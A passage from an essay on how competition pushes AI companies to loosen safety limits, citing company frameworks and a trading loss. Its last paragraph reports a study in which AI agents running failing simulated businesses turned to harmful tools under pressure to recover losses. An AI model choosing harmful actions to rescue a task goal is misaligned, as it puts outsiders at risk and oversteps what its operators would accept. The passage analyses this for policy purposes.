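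A company may loosen such limits when a rival drops them. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The contest model predicts this behavior from a company that would otherwise hold back alone.

Competition should put less pressure on companies to drop limits that protect the owner. Knight would have lost the same $460 million whether or not its rivals had limits, so a rival's lack of limits is a poor reason for a company to drop its own. Companies have more reason to drop limits that protect outsiders, because the company gains while other people bear the harm. Those limits need a law or an agreement that binds every competitor.

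Even self-protection can fail to motivate caution when a company has little left to lose. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) ran simulated businesses that often went bankrupt. They found that pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose, and that the tools offering a way out were often harmful. An AI company that believes second place is worthless is in a similar position once it falls behind, because it then believes it has very little left for caution to protect.
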